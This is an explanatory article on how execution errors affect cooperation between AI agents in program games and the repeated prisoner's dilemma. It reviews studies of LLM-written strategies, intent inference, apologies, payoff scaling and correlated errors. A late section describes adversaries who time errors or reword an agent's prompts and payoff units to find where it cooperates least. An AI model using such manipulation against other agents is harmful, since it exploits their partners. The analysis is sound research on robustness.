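Artificial agents can sometimes inspect each other's decision procedures, which people cannot do. In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other's code, and the programs play the prisoner's dilemma once. Tennenholtz (2004) showed that cooperation can be an equilibrium in this game. His program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they both cooperate, but if one submits a different program, the other's program defects.

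An equilibrium in which programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves breaks if one programmer adds a space or renames a variable. Conitzer and Oesterheld consider it of limited practical use because agents built for different purposes will have different code. They point to programs by Barasz and colleagues (2014) and Critch (2019) that cooperate when they can prove that the other program will cooperate too, and to a simpler one from Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium*. Oesterheld's program cooperates with a small probability. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. Conitzer's *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us* presents this as a way to make the equilibrium "less fragile".

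When two such programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on until one cooperates without running another simulation. Each earlier program in the chain then cooperates in response, so without errors both programs always cooperate, even if their code differs in irrelevant ways.

"Robust" here refers to differences in code. Errors in execution are another matter, because every simulation in the chain is an opportunity for one. Suppose each program's output, simulated or real, flips with probability ε. Let g be the probability of outright cooperation and x the probability that a program's output is "cooperate". A program means to cooperate with probability g + (1−g)x, so

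x = ε + (1−2ε)[g + (1−g)x],

which gives

x = [ε + (1−2ε)g] / [1 − (1−2ε)(1−g)].

The table shows the results at ε = 0.01 with the usual payoffs.

| Chance of outright cooperation (g) | Average number of programs in the chain | Cooperation rate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 66.4% | 2.55 |
| 10% | 10 | 91.5% | 2.91 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 97.1% | 2.97 |

The first row is the version that Conitzer and Oesterheld describe. A 1% error rate reduces its cooperation by a third because the average chain is long enough to make an error likely. As g goes to 0, the cooperation rate falls to one half, as it does for two tit-for-tat players in a long game.

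Oesterheld's program is generous tit-for-tat played through nested simulations instead of successive rounds, with g as the forgiveness probability. Without errors, it also has the same safe limit of 1/3. Above that limit, the other player would gain by submitting a program that sometimes defects.

Errors also give players a reason to deviate from Oesterheld's program. At g = 10% and ε = 0.01, a player who faces it earns 2.91 by submitting the same program and 2.96 by submitting one that always tries to cooperate. The gain is small, but it means that both players submitting Oesterheld's program is no longer an equilibrium. Unlike Oesterheld's program, Tennenholtz's cannot cooperate with a program whose code differs at all from its own, but errors affect it less. It runs no simulations, so an output error affects only one move and cooperation stays at 99%.

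### Strategies written by language models

Willis and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and let those strategies compete. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2026 with four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model received three kinds of prompt. One described the game directly, one disguised it as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, and one had the model criticise and rewrite its first attempt. For each of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, the model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which a model from the same provider turned into Python code.

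All 75 strategies played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the noisy condition, each move had a 10% chance of being flipped. Zúñiga Bolívar then used the results to simulate evolution among 12 agents, each with one of the three attitudes. Agents with higher payoffs reproduced more often, and their offspring replaced other agents until only one attitude remained. The simulation ran 500 times per condition, starting with either four agents of each attitude or eight aggressive agents and two of each of the others.

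With equal starting numbers, errors made aggressive takeovers more common in all 12 combinations. Cooperative takeovers fell most for GPT-5.4 Mini with the rewriting prompt, from 70% to 42%. They changed least for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same prompt, from 39% without errors to 41% with them. The two combinations therefore had similar rates with errors, but the more stable one had a much lower rate without them.

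Averaging the 12 combinations gives a clearer picture of what errors do.

| Starting population | Error rate | Aggressive takes over | Cooperative takes over | Neutral takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of each | 0 | 13% | 48% | 40% |
| Four of each | 10% | 29% | 37% | 34% |
| Eight aggressive, two of each other | 0 | 42% | 31% | 28% |
| Eight aggressive, two of each other | 10% | 65% | 18% | 17% |

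If attitude made no difference to payoffs, each attitude would take over in proportion to its starting numbers, which means a third of the time each in the first population, and 67%, 17% and 17% in the second. The noisy results are close to these figures. Zúñiga Bolívar correctly describes noise as shifting outcomes towards aggression, but the averages suggest that it does so mainly by removing the advantage that cooperative strategies otherwise have. It gives aggressive strategies little advantage of their own. With an aggressive majority and errors, only three of the 12 combinations produced aggressive takeovers more often than chance would.

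There is little evidence that newer models write more robust strategies. Errors reduced cooperative takeovers by an average of 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, against 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the earlier experiment. Zúñiga Bolívar estimates a standard error of about 7.8 points for the difference, so it is not statistically significant. For OpenAI's models, the reduction grew from 6 points for ChatGPT-4o to 15 for GPT-5.4 Mini. The results depend on one set of 75 strategies per combination, and another set from the same model might behave differently.

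### Inferring what the other agent meant

A strategy that forgives a fixed share of defections treats accidental and deliberate defections alike. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built agents that try to tell them apart. Each agent knows the error rate, estimates what its partner intended, and learns how its partner responds to events. It chooses moves partly for their payoff and partly for what they will reveal about the partner.

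The basic inference is an application of Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent believes with probability p that its partner meant to cooperate, and then sees a defection. The probability that the defection was an accident is

pε / [pε + (1−p)(1−ε)],

which exceeds one half only if p > 1−ε. The rarer errors are, the more trust forgiveness requires, because a defection is then less likely to be an accident. At a 1% error rate, an agent that was 98% sure of its partner should conclude that the chance of an accident is only about one in three.

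This threshold is for judging whether a defection was probably intended, and retaliating may not be the best move even if it was. A patient player facing tit-for-tat does better by not retaliating, even against a deliberate defection. An agent that retaliated whenever it thought a defection was probably intended would still start damaging cycles of retaliation.

Mahadew and Shock compared their agents, which infer a partner's intent, with similar agents that treated every move as intended. They report that inferring intent gave a consistent advantage over 5,000 rounds against tit-for-tat. The advantage may be small, since in their shorter tuning runs the chosen versions of the two agents scored within 0.05 points a round of each other at every error rate. Against win-stay, lose-shift, both kinds of agent learned to exploit the partner by defecting repeatedly, which scores about as much as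 mutual cooperation.

When two intent-inferring agents played each other, cooperation was high at a 5% error rate but collapsed between 10% and 15%, where mutual cooperation fell to a quarter of rounds. The agents were no worse at recognising accidents at the higher error rates, and could attribute up to two defections in five rounds to noise at all three. But their confidence that the partner would keep cooperating after mutual cooperation fell from 95% at the lowest error rate to 76% at the highest. Over the five rounds that the agents planned ahead, this lowered the estimated chance of unbroken cooperative intent from 79% to 26%. The loss of confidence was largely justified, because each agent's partner had begun to retaliate.

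The table compares the average payoffs of intent-inferring agents in the 1,000-round tuning runs with the calculated long-run payoffs of two generous tit-for-tat players, who forgive a third of defections.

| Error rate | Two intent-inferring agents | Two generous tit-for-tat players |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.85 | 3.00 |
| 5% | 2.80 | 2.86 |
| 10% | 2.76 | 2.74 |
| 15% | 2.36 | 2.64 |

The intent-inferring agents have to learn how to play, which lowers their payoff by 0.15 a round even without errors. Allowing for that, they do at least as well as the fixed rule at error rates up to 10% and clearly worse at 15%. They also do much better when they revise their view of the partner slowly. At a 5% error rate, agents that updated their model of the partner every 50 rounds earned the 2.80 in the table, while those that updated it every five rounds earned only 1.83. The people in the experiment by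 Fudenberg and colleagues also did better when they were slow to retaliate.

### Apologies and compensation

Agents that can talk can also admit a defection and offer to make up for it. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) studied this by pairing each of four models (GPT-5.5, Mistral Large 3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) with a copy of itself. The experimenters told both agents how the previous round had ended. Each agent then decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision and message, and chose its next move. The payoffs were penalties, so lower numbers were better.

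An apology did not reliably predict cooperation. After defecting against a cooperator, GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised and then cooperated, but GPT-5.5's partner cooperated only 66% of the time and Gemini's only 46%. Claude cooperated 73% of the time after apologising for such a defection and 41% of the time when it had not apologised. Mistral also apologised when it was the victim. In the version without any earlier history, both agents apologised in all 30 of those trials and then both defected.

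In a second experiment, agents that apologised could also take on part of the partner's penalty. The table shows the results when they did so after defecting against a cooperator, out of 30 trials per model.

| Model | Trials with compensation | Both then cooperated | Only the offender cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 29 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3 | 2 |
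| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 1 | 17 |

The agents chose when to offer compensation, so the figures do not show that it caused cooperation, even though it seems to work perfectly for two models and badly for the others. Mutual cooperation followed in 9 of the 16 trials in which Claude apologised without paying, a higher share than when it paid. The transfers also changed only the penalties shown to the agents, not later payoffs.

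The experiment did not directly test repair after mistakes, because the prompts presented the earlier defection as the agent's own choice. It also ended after one further move, which is too soon to judge some forms of repair. In 17 of Mistral's trials, the offender cooperated while the victim defected. Ufeoshi and colleagues treat this as a failure to reciprocate, but two tit-for-tat players, whether contrite or plain, would make the same moves in the round after a slip. In the following round, the contrite players would both cooperate, while the plain players would keep taking turns defecting.

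## Whether random-tremble models describe the errors AI systems make

The formulas so far, and the experiments that flip 10% of moves, treat an error as a coin toss that turns an intended move into its opposite. This rests on five assumptions:

- Errors are rare.
- They are random, so a slip carries no information about later moves.
- One player's errors are independent of the other's.
- The wording of the situation does not affect them.
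- They are either equally likely whatever they cost, as with a fixed flip rate, or rarer when they cost more, as in Myerson's proper equilibrium.

Selten introduced trembles to test equilibria and did not base them on measurements of human error. Anyone who uses them to predict how AI agents will fare therefore has to check the model's assumptions about errors against the agents' actual behavior.

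### Errors that depend on their cost

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced a model of error in 1995 that they fitted to experiments with people. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always. The usual version gives action a the probability

exp(λU(a)) / Σ exp(λU(b)),

where U(a) is the expected payoff of a, given how the others really play, and the sum runs over all available actions b. At λ = 0 players choose at random, and as λ grows their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

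In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 1 + p more than cooperating if the partner cooperates with probability p. The equilibrium therefore solves p = 1/(1 + exp(λ(1+p))). Cooperating counts as the error here, and at λ = 1 each player does it 23% of the time. The error rate falls as the stakes rise. Doubling all the payoffs, which has the same effect as doubling λ, lowers it to 10%, and multiplying them by ten lowers it to about 1 in 22,000.

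Language models pass one test of the quantal response model. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In Nash equilibrium, each player's choice probabilities keep the opponent indifferent, so they depend only on the opponent's payoffs. Quantal response players also respond to their own payoffs. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) found that six models with reasoning all responded to their own payoffs, with slopes between 0.33 and 0.36, where Nash equilibrium predicts zero.

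The model fits poorly in other games. For *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) collected 201,600 decisions from six OpenAI models in twelve games that Selten and Chmura had run with people. They measured the mismatch between the best-fitting quantal response equilibrium and actual play on a scale where 0 is a perfect fit. The mismatch averaged 0.009 for people and 0.243 for pairs of AI models. Part of the gap may come from averaging, since each human figure combines several groups of people while each AI figure covers one pairing.

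*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) found that a fixed rate of bluffing for each model predicted its choices in a bluffing game at least as well as quantal response did. The paper also fitted λ, the quantal response parameter, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The best value was zero for all six models with usable data, which implies choosing each move half the time, yet about nine in ten valid replies were cooperative. The cause seems to be the payoff formula used for the fit, which gives the future so little weight that defecting against a cooperative partner scores higher from about the second round on. Steady cooperation then looks like noise, because which choices count as errors depends on what the agent is assumed to be trying to do.

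### The same game at ten payoff scales

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the game's incentives unchanged. Play should stay the same if agents err at a fixed flip rate, but under quantal response errors should become much rarer as the multiplier grows. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, varied the scale in 10,000 ten-round games between copies of the same model. They used five models in the main analysis and a sixth in the appendix. The payoffs were penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, multiplied by one of ten constants from 0.01 to 1,000. The prompts were in five languages and told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish.

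To estimate error rates, Han and colleagues compared each agent's ten moves with four simple strategies (always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift) and counted the moves that differed from the closest match. The average counts imply error rates from 7% for Grok 4.20 to 21% for GPT-5.4 Nano.

| Model | Cooperation at smallest scale | Cooperation at largest scale | Departures at smallest scale | Departures at largest scale |
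|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 65% | 20% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79% | 68% | 5% | 14% |
| Qwen3 235B | 48% | 41% | 3% | 11% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 87% | 9% | 4% |

Han and colleagues warn that a symmetric flip rate is "a coarse abstraction" of why a model departs from a rule. Other causes include sensitivity to the prompt and reasoning about the end of the game, since the agents knew there would be ten rounds. Each agent is also matched afterwards to the closest of four strategies, so even one that chose at random would depart from that strategy in only about a third of rounds. An implied rate of 21% is therefore closer to random play than it sounds.

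The study does not test models of error against each other, but its results suggest that neither uniform trembles nor quantal response describes the errors correctly. Uniform trembles cannot explain why the departure rate changes with the scale of the payoffs. Quantal response predicts that the rate falls steeply as payoffs grow. The largest payoffs are 100,000 times the smallest, so even an agent that chose the worse of two actions 49.99% of the time at the smallest scale would almost never do so at the largest. The departure rate instead rose clearly in three AI models and fell only in Grok. This inference is tentative because a departure from the nearest simple strategy need not be a mistake.

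The prompt's wording also affected cooperation. Across the ten scales, Grok's cooperation varied from 14% to 100% in English but only from 39% to 77% in Chinese. Language may not be the only cause, because the Chinese and Arabic prompts listed penalties but told agents to maximise a reward. Qwen3 and Grok cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. Much of the effect of scale was already present in the opening move, before any mistake by the partner could have influenced the agent. Grok's cooperation on that move varied by 76 percentage points.

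If errors are this common, results that assume vanishingly rare mistakes are of little use. Forgiving strategies still help, but less. At an error rate of 7%, two contrite tit-for-tat players average 2.86 points a round and two generous ones average 2.81. At 21%, these averages fall to 2.62 and 2.54, while players who choose at random get 2.25. Han and colleagues also simulated evolution among the four simple strategies. At the original payoffs, the long-run share of the population that always defected was 28% without errors, 61% at a 5% error rate and 94% at 20%.

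### Misread games and one-sided errors

An agent can also be wrong about which game it is playing. Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, swapped the payoffs of "cooperate" and "defect", so that "defect" became the cooperative choice. When the prompt named the iterated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo still chose "cooperate" in every run. When the prompt omitted the name but kept the labels, GPT-4o chose "defect" in 35% of runs with reasoning and 70% without, and Mistral-Nemo did so in at most 15%. When the prompt called the actions X and Y and replaced prison terms with dollars, both models chose the action equivalent to "defect" in 70% to 100% of runs. These are 2024 models, so newer ones may do better, and Ong recorded only the opening move in 20 runs per condition.

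Forgiveness cannot correct this error. If two agents both misread the swapped game, each chooses "cooperate" and sees the other do the same, so neither sees anything to forgive, even though both receive the payoffs of mutual defection.

Other errors happen in only one direction. In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's experiment, the software recorded an empty reply as a defection. One model, Kimi K2, often used up its output limit on hidden reasoning, and 78% of its moves in the repeated prisoner's dilemma became defections this way. When errors only produce defections, two tit-for-tat players end up defecting forever, because they need an accidental cooperation to recover. Generous players can recover without one, and they still cooperate in 97% of moves when the one-sided error rate is 1%.

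### Habits that look like errors

Random errors average out over many rounds, but systematic ones do not. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and had them choose whether to pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended below 120 units, there was a stated probability that all players would lose the units they had kept. When that probability was zero, paying in helped nobody and left the player with less. Four of the five models still paid in between 18 and 37 units on average.

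Sampling noise does not seem to explain the models' contributions. Huynh and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero at two positive risk levels, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, and average contributions barely changed. Wording had a larger effect. With no risk and neutral wording, Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed 18.0 units, but it contributed only 0.3 when the prompt added that only the player's own cash mattered. The same addition lowered Grok's contribution only from 39.8 to 36.7.

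Qwen3 had a more damaging habit of stopping its contributions in the last round. Its copies typically contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds, and then almost all of them contributed nothing. Groups of six copies reached the target in only 2% of games, although repeating their previous contributions in the last round would have been enough every time. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always succeeded, but when one Qwen3 agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Gemini's agents contributed exactly what the target required, which is an equilibrium when the risk is high but leaves no margin for a shortfall. Groups of Claude Haiku contributed slightly too much, so they could still succeed with a Qwen3 agent in the group.

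If an AI system repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake, its partners can learn to expect it and plan around it. A strategy that forgives each instance as an accident doesn't use that information.

### Errors that copies share

Two players' errors are probably not independent when both are copies of one model, because whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the other. Strong evidence suggests that even different models share errors, though it comes from questions and forecasts rather than games. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. More accurate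 models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors overlap more.

Suppose two cooperating players defect by accident in the same round. Two tit-for-tat players copy each other's defection and stay in mutual defection until another error. Two win-stay, lose-shift players each earn only 1, so both switch and cooperate in the next round. Contrite players also recover in one round, because both have lost their good standing and cooperate to regain it. Generous players recover by chance. If they forgive a third of defections, they need 4.2 rounds on average to return to mutual cooperation, compared with 3 when only one player defects by accident.

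If two players each make errors independently in 10% of rounds, both err in the same round 1% of the time, but if their errors always coincide, this happens 10% of the time. The table shows the long-run average payoffs in each case when both players use the same strategy.

| Strategy | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (q = 1/3) | 2.74 | 2.66 |
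| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.60 | 2.80 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.81 | 2.80 |

When errors are shared, win-stay, lose-shift goes from performing much worse than generous tit-for-tat to performing much better. It is still not quite an equilibrium at these payoffs, so contrite tit-for-tat looks safer, but only against execution errors.

Real pairs of models probably lie between the two columns. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a way to measure where they lie. It pairs repeated answers from two models and, among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, calculates the share in which both are wrong in the same way. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who means to cooperate can err only by defecting, so two simultaneous errors always match. At a 10% error rate, the measure would therefore be about 5% for independent errors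 and 100% for fully shared ones.

### Errors that an adversary chooses

An adversary can choose when an error happens, so it needs only two to end cooperation between two tit-for-tat players. It first makes one player defect. In the next round the other player retaliates, and the adversary makes the first player defect again instead of cooperating. Both players then keep defecting and earn 1 each per round until another error occurs. With random errors, they would average 2.25 each per round.

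A partner can also be an adversary who passes off deliberate defections as accidents. Forgiveness tuned to average conditions gains a little with honest partners but loses a lot against a dishonest one. Suppose a designer expects a 21% error rate and raises generous tit-for-tat's forgiveness from one third to two thirds. The average payoff when two such players meet rises from 2.54 to 2.67, but a constant defector now earns 3.67 against one of them and leaves it with 0.33.

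An agent can limit its losses by limiting how many defections it forgives. If it ignores defections only while they make up at most 10% of rounds, a partner who uses the whole allowance earns 3.2 a round and leaves the agent with 2.7. The agent cannot tell this partner from an honest one with a 10% error rate, but it loses only 0.3 a round.

An adversary could also exploit wording. Rewording the rules of Pechon-Elkins and Chun's bluffing game raised GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate from 8% to at least 65%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed near 59%. Neither their study nor the payoff-scaling study involved an attacker, but someone who writes the messages an agent reads, or chooses the units of its payoffs, could look for the version in which it cooperates least. Against such an adversary, an agent's lowest cooperation rate is more relevant than its average. In the payoff-scaling study, Grok cooperated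 71% of the time on average, but only 14% of the time in English at the smallest scale.

### What tremble models are still good for

Random-tremble models remain useful partly because a single error rate is enough to calculate how often two strategies cooperate, what they earn and whether either player would gain by deviating. They also provide a minimum test, because any agent will sometimes slip for no systematic reason. A pair of agents that cannot recover from such slips, as two tit-for-tat players cannot, is unfit for harder conditions. Passing the test is weaker evidence that a pair can handle those conditions, because the ranking of strategies changes when both players err at the same time.

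Language models also make random errors because they usually produce text by sampling. A model that gives the wrong move a 2% probability will choose it about once in 50 tries. The sampling formula has the same form as quantal response, with the model's internal scores divided by the temperature in place of λ times the payoffs. Pechon-Elkins and Chun point out that their data cannot separate the two. But the gap between a model's scores need not grow with the gap between payoffs, which may be why higher stakes do not reliably reduce departures.

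Sampling can be independent for a given prompt while the error rate varies between prompts. Suppose two copies never slip under half of all wordings and slip 20% of the time under the other half. Their average error rate is 10%, but they slip together in 2% of rounds, twice as often as independent errors at that rate would imply. A partner who sees a slip can rule out the error-free wordings and should expect a 20% error rate for the rest of the game. Although each slip is random, a model with a single 10% tremble rate would underestimate both how often the copies slip together and how often a partner should expect errors after seeing one.
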